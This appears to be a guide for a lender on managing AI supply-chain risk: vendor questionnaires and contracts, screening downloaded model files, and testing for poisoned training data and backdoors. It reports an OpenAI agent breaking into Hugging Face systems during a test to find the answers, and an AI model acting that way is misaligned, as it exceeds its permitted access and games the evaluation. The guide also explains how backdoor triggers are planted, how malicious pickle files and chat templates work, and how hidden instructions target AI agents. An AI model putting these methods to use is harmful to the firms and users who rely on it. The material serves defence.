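A useful answer from a vendor contains something the lender can check. The lender can't test or enforce a statement like "We follow responsible AI principles." If the vendor instead says "We delete prompts after 30 days, and our auditor tested this in March," the lender can write the 30-day limit into the contract and request the auditor's report.

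Many suppliers will instead send a certificate or a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, in which an independent auditor describes the supplier's controls. The scope is the first thing to check, because a report on the supplier's data centres may not cover the team that updates the model. In its 2023 guidance, the Federal Reserve advises banks to consider whether such a report is relevant to the service they are buying.

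### The argument over questionnaires and certificates

Standard questionnaires and certificates could reduce the work firms duplicate when they review the same suppliers. Suppose 200 banks use the same 40 suppliers and each bank spends 40 hours reviewing each supplier, for a total of 320,000 hours. If one assessor instead spent 200 hours on each supplier, and each bank then needed only 10 hours per supplier for questions about its own use, the total would be 88,000 hours. Small firms would gain most, because they often lack the staff for a full review and the bargaining power to get answers.

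Britain and the United States both have plans for assuring third-party AI. The British adoption plan recommends a voluntary, industry-led assurance scheme, which the industry might later standardise with regulators and government, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT publishes financial services AI adoption plan* (2026). Under techUK's description of the scheme, a qualified assessor would examine providers of models and applications against agreed standards, and regulators could accept the certificate as evidence of basic due diligence. techUK represents technology companies, which would benefit from having fewer questionnaires to fill in. The UK government (2026) accepted the recommendations addressed to government, but this one depends mainly on industry.

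The American plan is more detailed. Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* (2026) relays a report that the FDIC is working on it with trade associations. Under the draft terms in *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), independent assessors would examine suppliers and their products, and a public registry would show the scope and date of each certificate. A bank could rely on a certificate when taking on a supplier, and examiners would accept this. The bank would still have to manage the supplier afterwards, and the certificate would not protect it from enforcement if it did so badly.

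The main objection to these documents is that they rarely cover how the model behaves. An auditor can confirm that only authorised staff may change the model without learning how often it misreads a credit note or whether it follows instructions hidden in an invoice. Test results also go out of date. If a provider renews its certificate every January and replaces the model every three months, the certificate describes the current model for only a quarter of the year.

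The Consumer Bankers Association report makes a related argument about due diligence in general. It argues that a bank with good monitoring and a tested way to cut off a failing supplier is safer than one with extensive paperwork and no such plan. Members of the trade groups behind the report would benefit from lighter paperwork, but the argument is sound for models that change often. It is weaker for facts that monitoring won't reveal, such as whether the provider keeps customers' invoices.

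A well-designed scheme could meet part of the objection. The American draft allows certificates to cover a particular model and assessments to include technical testing. A certificate would be much more useful if it named the version tested and lapsed when the provider replaced that version. Finding enough assessors may be difficult. Britain had more than 524 companies in its AI assurance market in 2024, but independent third-party assessors were a relatively small part of it, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. For now, the lender can reasonably let a certificate replace its questions about the provider's buildings, staff and backups, and use the time saved to test the model with its own documents.

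### Testing the answers

The MindForge handbook uses the term "compensatory testing" for testing a product to fill gaps in a vendor's disclosure. Suppose Vendor 2 says its summaries leave out an important fact in no more than 1% of fraud alerts. The lender takes 300 old alerts whose outcomes it knows, has the product summarise them, and asks an experienced analyst to mark each summary that omits an important fact. At a 1% rate, the lender would expect three. The analyst finds nine, and a 1% rate would produce nine or more in fewer than one in 200 such tests.

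The vendor may have reported its figure honestly but tested on short alerts from card companies, while the lender's alerts include long loan histories. Whatever the explanation, the lender now has a figure for its own work and a reason to ask for a correction or a lower price. Even if the test had found no omissions in 300 alerts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

The lender cannot test other answers from outside, such as whether a provider deletes the invoices it receives or trains on them. For those answers, the lender needs an independent auditor's statement or a contractual promise, and it should send as little confidential data as the task allows.

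### Contract terms, and what to do when a provider refuses

A large model provider usually offers a small customer its standard contract. The table covers the case where the lender asks for each term but does not get it. Version pinning is the right to keep using one fixed version of a model.

| Term | Failure it guards against | What a small firm can do when refused |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | The model starts reading dates differently overnight | Follow the provider's public change notices; run test invoices with known answers every day |
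| Version pinning | The firm's tests describe a model it no longer uses | Look for a cloud reseller that offers fixed versions; use an open-weight model for the most sensitive task |
| Limits on use of customer data | The provider keeps invoices or trains on them, and their contents leak | Remove names and account numbers where the task allows; choose a service that does not store requests |
| Control over subcontractors | A vendor moves the text to another model, cloud or country | Ask for the current list at every renewal; keep the most confidential documents out of the product |
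| Audit | The provider's security is worse than it claims | Accept an independent report after checking its scope; share the cost of an audit with other customers |
| Incident notice | The firm learns of a breach from the news and keeps sending data meanwhile | Watch the provider's status and security pages; be ready to cancel access keys at once |
| Termination and return of data | Fees, short notice or missing records trap the firm or strand it | Avoid long commitments; keep prompts, test results and customised data in the firm's own files |

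Notice of a change is useful only if it gives the firm enough time to test and approve the new version. The lender might need two working days to run 1,000 old invoices through it, five to correct its prompt and two for approval. That would take up almost all of a 14-day notice period, while 30 days would leave time for a second attempt. Solicitors Journal suggests asking for a test environment and a right to defer the change as well. Pinning a version lets the firm delay the change, but only until the provider retires the old version, so the contract should also say how long each version will remain available.

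A subcontractor clause should cover the model itself. Otherwise, Vendor 2 could replace Provider A's model with a cheaper one and still deliver "fraud-alert summaries" as the contract describes them. An incident clause should cover more than stolen data. The vendor might not consider it a security breach if an agent changes a customer's record without authority, or if a faulty update makes a model produce wrong account numbers, but the lender would still want to know and may have its own reporting deadlines.

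Termination rights would not have kept Anthropic's two models running in June 2026, but a good clause could have let customers leave without a penalty and recover fees they had paid in advance. The 2023 American guidance also suggests giving the bank a right to terminate without penalty if its regulator directs it to.

Some providers offer an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses, instead of giving the lender information or control. The lender should compare the indemnity's limit with what it could lose. If the lender pays $30,000 a year and the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, a faulty update that misdirects $180,000 would leave the lender at least $150,000 short, unless it recovered some of the money from the recipients. Compensating the lender afterward also would not help a supplier who was paid late.

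A bank can keep negotiating after a vendor refuses a term. The 2023 guidance mentions negotiating as a group with other institutions, and banks at the Consumer Bankers Association roundtable said that pointing vendors to the guidance's detailed provisions helped them get answers. They feared that a shorter, more general text would make this less effective. The September proposal would make it easier for examiners to accept a missing term, but it could also make the term harder for banks to obtain.

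If the provider still refuses, the lender can change how it uses the model instead of changing the contract. It might let the model read invoices but not the bank details on them, which the lender would take only from its own supplier records. A provider that won't promise notice of changes may be acceptable for that task, but not for one where the model chooses which account to pay.

### Recording the decision

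The last step is to write a short record of what the firm asked for, what it received and why it went ahead. For the invoice reader, it might read as follows. Provider A refused an audit but supplied an independent security report, which does not cover model updates. It offers 14 days' notice of changes. The model misread 5 of 1,000 old invoices. The lender checks every account number against its supplier records, and staff can enter invoices by hand during an outage. The head of payments accepts the remaining risk until 30 June or until the provider announces a new version, whichever comes first.

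One person should have the authority to refuse, and it should not be the manager whose project depends on the decision. The record should also list the conditions that would reopen the decision, such as a new subcontractor, a rise in errors or permission for the software to pay small invoices without approval. That last change would require a new ranking even if the provider, model and contract stayed the same.

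## Checking downloaded model files before loading them

The lender's contract gives it some control over its hosted model, but it has no contract for the supplier-matching model, which a developer downloaded for free from a hub. The lender has only the files, and it must examine them before its server opens any of them, because just opening a model file can give an attacker control of the server.

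### Why opening a pickle file can run code

Saving a model turns an object in a program's memory into a file, and loading the file rebuilds the object. Some file formats, such as CSV, hold only values, but a pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the object. Python carries out these instructions when it loads the file, and some of them make Python find a function by name and call it with arguments from the file.

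Legitimate models stored as pickle files need to call functions, for example to create a table of numbers of the right size before filling it with weights. But whoever makes the file chooses the functions, and Python also has functions that start other programs or read private files. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, and that malicious pickle models on Hugging Face have stolen credentials and given attackers remote control of computers.

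Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month. Users downloaded pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month. In *DITTO* (2026), Qin, Li and colleagues found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two samples differ too much to give a rate of decline, but newer models seem to use pickle less. Firms keep using old models for years, though. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM have also all published recent models in pickle, so a well-known publisher doesn't guarantee a safe format.

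Hugging Face released an alternative, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds the weights and a description of how to arrange them, with no instructions to run. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, has a weights-only setting that still reads pickle files but lets them call only a short list of functions that ordinary weights need. It stops loading if a file tries to call anything else. The setting has been on by default since version 2.6.

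The setting also blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 of them (15.4%) contained a file it would reject. A developer whose model is blocked can turn the protection off with one word of code, and some libraries turn it off so that their models will load. The lender should therefore have every blocked model reported to someone other than the developer who is waiting for it.

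### What the safer formats leave exposed

A model download can include executable code alongside a safetensors file. Some models have unusual designs that the standard libraries don't support, so their publishers supply Python code to load them. Hugging Face's main library for language models runs this code only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose configuration file pointed to an attacker's Python code. For anyone who had set the option, loading the model would run the attacker's code before the software read any weights. The same Hugging Face account later published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved within a day, and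 JFrog found no real victims.

Leaving the option off helps only if the software enforces that setting. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in Hugging Face's library for image-generating models that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. Earlier, in June, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) described a Hugging Face flaw that also let malicious models run code.

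Attackers can also alter a model's chat template. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones, which had 2,428 downloads in total. In the campaign the researcher studied most closely, an altered template made the model begin its answers with a command, and a user who ran the command installed a program that stole passwords. Chatting with the model did no harm by itself, according to a Russian report, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). It adds that three of the five repositories carried hidden instructions for AI agents that can run commands without a person. The lender's matching model has no chat template, because it produces lists of numbers. An open-weight fallback for the invoice reader would have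 one, and someone should read it before the model is loaded.

The loading software can also contain bugs. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined loading methods advertised as secure and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a model file run any code its author wanted. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, another popular library. Their survey of practitioners suggested that names like "safe mode" lead people to trust these settings more than they should. The lender should therefore keep its loading software up to date and open every new model first on an isolated machine, even if the weights are in safetensors. None of these measures detects backdoors in the weights themselves, which need a different kind of test.

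### Loading pickle files under a tighter rule

Some firms need a model that exists only as a pickle file and that the weights-only setting rejects. PickleBall, a system built by Kellas and colleagues, creates a list of allowed functions for each type of model by analysing the source code of the library that produced it to find which functions a normal model of that type needs. This took a median of 14 seconds per library. PickleBall then replaces Python's usual pickle reader and blocks calls to any function outside the list. If a file mentions an unlisted function without calling it, PickleBall inserts a harmless placeholder and continues loading, but stops the program if it later tries to use the placeholder.

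PickleBall was tested on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones, 82 from earlier studies of Hugging Face and two added for the test. It stopped all 84 malicious payloads and loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%), adding about 2.6% to the loading time. The weights-only setting also stopped all 84 but loaded only 157 of the benign models (62.3%).

The results for each library are more useful to a firm than either average. The 95 benign models that the weights-only setting rejected all came from four libraries, for recognising images, processing audio and tagging text. The setting loaded every model from the other 12 libraries, including all 76 from `sentence_transformers`, a library for making embeddings. The lender's matching model is of that kind, so PyTorch's built-in setting is probably enough. A firm that reads photographs of damaged cars would be more likely to need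 PickleBall, but even that might not load its model, since PickleBall loaded only 19 of the 63 models from the two image-recognition libraries. PickleBall is also research software, and five of the 16 libraries had to be edited by hand before it could analyse them.

Stopping all 84 attacks in the sample is a strong result, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, even if future attacks resembled these. Qin and colleagues later judged that one of the 84 was harmless, which hardly changes the figure. Kellas and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could do damage with only the permitted functions.

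### Comparing the scanners

A scanner examines a file and reports anything suspicious, but a person still decides whether to load it. Qin and colleagues compared three established scanners with their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle models. The established scanners mostly check the names of the functions a file calls. DITTO works through the file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to check whether the file's use of each function makes sense for rebuilding a model.

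| Scanner | Files it managed to scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |

The percentages for flagged and missed files exclude files the tool failed to scan. This makes ModelScan's results look better than they are, because it gave no result for a fifth of the files. A firm should treat "no result" as a failed check.

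False alarms matter because malicious models are rare. Suppose a bank scans 1,000 harmless models a year and an analyst needs half an hour to clear each alert. PickleScan would raise about 287 false alarms, which would take 143 hours to clear, while DITTO would raise seven, which would take three and a half hours. After clearing 280 false alarms, an analyst may check the next alert less carefully.

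The comparison probably favours DITTO somewhat, because much of the test set came from models that Hugging Face's scanning had failed to process or had wrongly labelled unsafe, and it included two attacks that Qin and colleagues had devised. DITTO's accuracy depends on the language model behind it. When they replaced the default with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, most of them demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO classified every file correctly. A firm that uses such a scanner has another third-party model to manage, and should retest the scanner whenever that model changes.

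In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) describe RE-MOAT, which runs the model and monitors its effects on the computer instead of examining how an attacker has written the file. A model that is loading or answering has little reason to start another program or open a network connection, so RE-MOAT reports any action outside a short list of expected ones. They tested it on 77,974 real files from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from PickleBall's test set. It detected every type of attack they tried and raised almost no false alarms. It works with several file formats and covers the period after loading, when some attacks begin. RE-MOAT and DITTO are hard to rank because their test sets differ, but the two tools would work well together, since the lender has to run the model on an isolated machine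 anyway.

Attackers can evade any scanner, so a clean result lowers the risk without removing it. Warnings are also easy to ignore. Hugging Face had labelled about a third of the scanned files in the *DITTO* sample "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and all 21 turned out to be harmless. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source code for 16,977 models that a public security database had flagged, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in more than 5,000 projects. A flag can mean only that a model uses a risky format, so many of these projects may not have been harmed. But none of the common coding patterns they identified checked where the model came from. A scan protects the lender only if the lender's server can't load a model that failed the scan.

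### Two incidents at Hugging Face in 2026

In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word, but added instructions to run a script that came with the files. On Windows, the script installed a program that collected saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

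Those numbers were almost certainly inflated. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found that 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two automatic-looking patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. It also found six repositories under another account that contained nearly the same script. Hugging Face removed the fake after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password and key stored on it.

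Checking the publisher's name would have helped the victims, because OpenAI did not own the Open-OSS account. A developer who started from OpenAI's website would not have reached that account. Safetensors and the weights-only setting would not have helped, because the victims ran the script themselves.

In July, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials for the company's services. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and it checked its own published software and found it clean. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had caused the breach during an internal test of their hacking skills, while looking for the answers.

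*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later, more detailed account by Hugging Face, covering activity between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. It also read some technical records of search queries and got into the company's internal network and source-control systems, but Hugging Face found no effect on any other customer's models or packages.

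This intruder wanted test answers, but another with the same access might have replaced the weights of a popular model. Even a developer who checked the publisher's name would then have downloaded the replacement. Hugging Face's findings are reassuring, but they come from its own investigation. If the lender had recorded the hashes of its matching model's files in June, it could have downloaded the files again in July and compared the hashes within minutes.

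### An intake procedure

The lender can protect against both kinds of incident by bringing in every outside model through the same process. For the matching model, the steps might be as follows.

1. Confirm the publisher. The developer starts at the model maker's own website and follows its link to the hub. If the link leads to a volunteer's compressed copy, the developer looks for the original.
2. Fix the exact revision. Hugging Face keeps the history of each repository, and the usual name, "main", points to whatever the publisher uploaded last. The developer records the long identifier of one revision and downloads that one.
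3. Convert the weights on an isolated machine. This is a temporary machine with no network connection, passwords or customer data. The developer opens the pickle file there with the weights-only setting and saves the weights as safetensors.
4. Scan the original files and the converted ones, including the configuration file, and watch what the model does when it runs. A missing result counts as a failure, and so does an attempt to reach the network.
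5. Record a hash of every file, both original and converted.
6. Sign the list of hashes. Someone other than the developer reviews the results and signs.
7. Copy the approved files to an internal store, which developers can read but can't change. The lender then destroys the temporary machine.
8. Let production load only from that store. The payment server can't connect to the hub, and each time it starts, it checks the signature and the hashes before opening the model.

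Conversion can introduce mistakes, so the developer also runs 200 made-up invoices through the original and converted models before removing the temporary machine. If both models match each invoice to the same supplier, and the distances between embeddings differ by less than 0.0001, the conversion has probably worked. A larger difference could mean the developer left out a file or saved the weights with less precision.

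Any Python code in the bundle needs a separate decision. The simplest rule is for the lender to refuse models that need custom loading code, since many embedding models don't. If it has to accept one, a developer reads the code line by line, and the lender stores the approved copy with the weights so a later change on the hub can't reach the server.

The last step often fails without anyone noticing. Many model libraries look for a file on the local disk and, if it isn't there, download it from the hub. If someone forgets to copy the tokenizer into the store, a server with internet access will download the publisher's latest version, and the model will still work. With the connection blocked, the server reports a missing file, which causes a short delay but lets the lender see what went wrong.

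### What a hash and a signature prove

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. If a downloaded file's hash matches the recorded one, that proves the file has not changed since the hash was recorded, but not that it was safe then. The source of the hash also matters, because an intruder who can replace a file on a web page can usually replace the hash printed beside it.

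Converting the model from pickle to safetensors changes the file's hash, so the lender can't compare the converted file with anything the publisher released. The lender therefore records both hashes, using the original's for comparisons with the hub and the converted file's for checks on its own server.

A signature links a file to the holder of a secret key. The signer uses that key to sign the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The lender still has to decide whose keys to accept, because the maker of the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with their own key and produced a valid signature. A thief who steals a publisher's key can also sign any file as that publisher.

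The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a specification for signing models. The signing tool computes a hash for every file in the model bundle, lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file that is distributed with the model. This protects the configuration file and chat template, which someone could change without invalidating a signature on the weights alone. The specification works with any model format and lets signers prove their identity in several ways, including with an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore, a free service that links a signature to an account such as an email address and records it in a public log.

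Many models on public hubs have no publisher's signature, so the lender would often have only its own. The lender's signature proves that its reviewer approved these files, which is what the payment server needs to verify, but it doesn't show who made them.

| What goes wrong | Does the lender's hash check catch it? | Does a publisher's signature catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the weights in the lender's store | Yes | Yes, if the lender kept the publisher's original files |
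| An intruder at the hub replaces the weights before the lender downloads them | No, because the lender records the hash of the replacement | Yes, unless the intruder also has the publisher's key |
| An impostor publishes a fake under a similar name | No | Only if the lender insists on the real publisher's key |
| The publisher releases a model with a backdoor | No | No |
| The model confuses suppliers with similar names | No | No |

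Only tests of the model's behaviour could reveal the last two problems.

### A bill of materials for the matching model

The lender records the intake results in an AI bill of materials. The two common formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, a foundation that works on software security, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both were originally for listing software components and later gained fields for models and datasets. A short CycloneDX entry for the matching model might contain the following, with the long identifiers shortened.

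| CycloneDX field | Entry | How the lender uses it |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | `machine-learning-model` | Separates models from ordinary software in a search |
| `name` and `version` | invoice-matcher, revision 4e9b…71 | Identifies the exact files it approved |
| `supplier` | The developer named on the model's official website | Shows whom to contact and whose warnings to follow |
| `hashes` | SHA-256: 7d1f…c0 | Checks the file on the server |
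| `pedigree` | Converted from a pickle file, SHA-256: a83c…5e; fine-tuned from a public base model | Finds problems inherited from an earlier model |
| `licenses` | Apache-2.0 | Confirms that commercial use is allowed |
| `modelCard` | Produces embeddings of English text; training data only partly disclosed | Records known limits and missing answers |
| `components` | Tokenizer and configuration file, each with its own hash | Covers the rest of the bundle |
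| `dependencies` | PyTorch and the embedding library, with exact versions | Shows whether a newly discovered loader bug affects the lender |

In SPDX, the model would be an `AIPackage` linked to its training data by a `trainedOn` relationship. The format matters less than whether the lender's other security tools can read it.

The list is most useful when someone reports a problem with a model. HiddenLayer published the hashes of the malicious files it found in May, and a firm with a searchable list of its own could have checked for them in a few minutes. Problems inherited from a base model take more work to trace. Nguyen and colleagues found 419 models that other people had fine-tuned from flagged ones. If the lender left out the `pedigree` field, a warning about the base model would not lead it to the matching model, which has a different name and different hashes.

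Some entries are much more reliable than others. The lender can recompute a hash at any time, but it has to rely on the supplier's description of the training data. It should write "unknown" where it has no answer, because an empty field could also mean that nobody asked. The software that installs the model should write the list automatically. If developers have to update it by hand, someone will eventually upgrade PyTorch and forget to update the list, and the lender will check the next warning against a version it no longer runs.

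## Reviewing training data and testing for hidden behaviour

Hash checks and file scans cannot show what a model learned in training. That matters more when a model makes decisions. Suppose the lender plans to add a model that labels each invoice "approve" or "hold". It will fine-tune an open-weight language model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, in this case 20,000 labelled invoices from its own records and a vendor.

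### How a phrase becomes a trigger

Someone who can edit those 20,000 invoices chooses a phrase that real suppliers never use, such as "harmonised cartage terms". They add 250 invoices that staff should hold because the bank account is new and there is no purchase order. They put the phrase in each one and label it "approve".

During training, software compares the model's answer for each invoice with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to make the labelled answer more likely. Apart from the phrase, the planted invoices look like others labelled "hold", so the model can fit their labels most easily by learning to associate the phrase with "approve". The finished model then has a backdoor, with the phrase as its trigger. Its other decisions hardly change, because no genuine invoice contains the phrase.

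Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a similar example in *ToxScreen*. They trained models to label messages "safe" or "unsafe" and planted triggers that changed "unsafe" labels to "safe". In a model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights), the strongest trigger raised the share of harmful messages labelled safe from 8% to 96%. The same attack mostly failed on one 8-billion-parameter model.

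Poisoning can also do damage without a trigger. Zeng and colleagues list attacks that corrupt the labels in fraud data so that the trained model misses more fraud overall. Ordinary accuracy tests can reveal this if the attacker hasn't also corrupted the test data.

### Three places where data enters

The model's original developer first pretrains it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted web comment would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into saved copies of such pages, and 5.5% of those then passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so someone who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final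 set would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which automated software could do. No text in online advertisements got through.

Fine-tuning is the second point of entry, and its data comes from far fewer people. At the lender, they include the staff who approved old invoices, the vendor's labellers, and anyone with write access to the folder. An attacker at this stage doesn't have to get past a web crawler or a quality filter.

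New training data can also enter while the model is in use. Suppose staff review the invoices that the model holds back, and the lender adds their decisions to the training set each month. A supplier could put "harmonised cartage terms" on many small, genuine invoices, which staff would correctly approve. After a few rounds of retraining, the model might treat the phrase as a reason to approve, and the supplier could then add it to a fraudulent invoice. Every label in this attack is correct, and the supplier doesn't break into the lender's systems. Zeng and colleagues describe similar attacks on credit and fraud models, in which repeated retraining gradually moves the line between acceptable and suspicious cases.

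### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, so that a poisoned model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

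One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to plant the hidden behaviour, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

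The lender should therefore count suspicious examples rather than rely on a low percentage. But the number 250 applies to teaching a model to produce gibberish, which is easy and does little harm beyond making a service useless. The largest model was also small by current standards, and the team did not give the pretrained models the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far along its training is, so "near-constant" is an approximation.

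In the most important follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily appear on Anthropic's own machines. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and 32 attempts at each triggering request, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once for 92.7% of the requests, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for the smallest.

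That 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the largest agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. Hu and colleagues show that a pretraining backdoor can lead to a harmful action, and that the poisoned models score as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. Neither study shows that 250 documents on the web could make a finished assistant redirect a payment.

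In finance, the obvious equivalent of their trigger is the name of a particular bank. The bank's own documents would include that name constantly, but a model publisher's tests probably never would. A firm therefore has good reason to test with its own documents, even if the publisher has already tested the model thoroughly.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to behave well until a trigger, such as a particular year, appeared in the prompt, and then to write insecure code. These backdoors survived standard safety training, and training the models against inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect. Souly and colleagues point out that the backdoors were introduced during fine-tuning, so the experiment did not show what would happen to a backdoor introduced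 during pretraining.

In later studies, how well a backdoor survived further training depended on the kind of training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that fine-tuning on clean examples weakened a backdoor, while reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, generally preserved what remained of it and sometimes strengthened it. Souly and colleagues also saw a backdoor fade slowly as they continued pretraining on clean text.

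In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, however, clean fine-tuning made the backdoor effective. The raw model rarely issued the planted command because it had not yet learned the format in which an agent gives commands. Fine-tuning taught it that format. A lender that tests only the downloaded model could therefore miss such a backdoor, so it should also test the fine-tuned model.

The evidence on model size also conflicts. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over another in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, found that larger models kept less of it after fine-tuning. A general preference may be easier to train away than a response to a specific trigger, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Until someone settles this, the lender shouldn't count on its own fine-tuning to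 remove hidden behaviour from a model.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the lender runs 3,000 randomly chosen old invoices through the finished model and it gets them all right. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The lender can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on no more than about 0.1% of such invoices, or two a month at its current volume. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the same answer quickly.

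The calculation assumes that future invoices will resemble the tested ones, but an attacker can deliberately submit invoices that don't. None of the 3,000 invoices contained "harmonised cartage terms", so the result would be the same with or without the backdoor. The model could process every ordinary invoice correctly and still fail on all of the attacker's.

Testers have almost no chance of guessing a backdoor's trigger phrase. Most of the experiments in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) use a model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 2.4 billion two-token phrases. If each of 3,000 tests tried a different one, the chance of finding a two-token trigger would be about one in 800,000. Many triggers are longer, which makes them even harder to guess.

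Real backdoors sometimes respond to inputs that only partly match the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found that a single token from a longer trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in their smallest model. Hughes and colleagues planted a trigger based on references to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off. Testers can therefore find a backdoor with inputs that are close to the trigger, although an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase.

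The lender is more likely to find hidden behaviour if it tests conditions that an attacker might choose, such as the lender's own name, the names of its largest suppliers and amounts just below an approval limit. It should also run tests with the system date set forward. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sent out passwords only when its system date was in 2026, so it would have passed any test with a 2025 date.

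### Scanning open-weight models for triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue under 510 settings, and the model often writes out pieces of its training data. The scanner collects recurring strings, puts each one in front of ordinary questions, and looks for three signs of a trigger: little of the model's attention goes to the question, its answers become more predictable, and they differ sharply from its usual ones. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

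This works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the memorisation step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

Khilar's method reads the weights without running the model. It subtracts the weights of the trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned one and measures how strongly the difference responds to each token in the vocabulary. Because all fine-tuning runs make some of the same changes, the method also needs about five clean fine-tuned models to show which changes are normal. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. But Khilar tested mainly small models, and an attacker who knew the method could evade it without weakening the backdoor.

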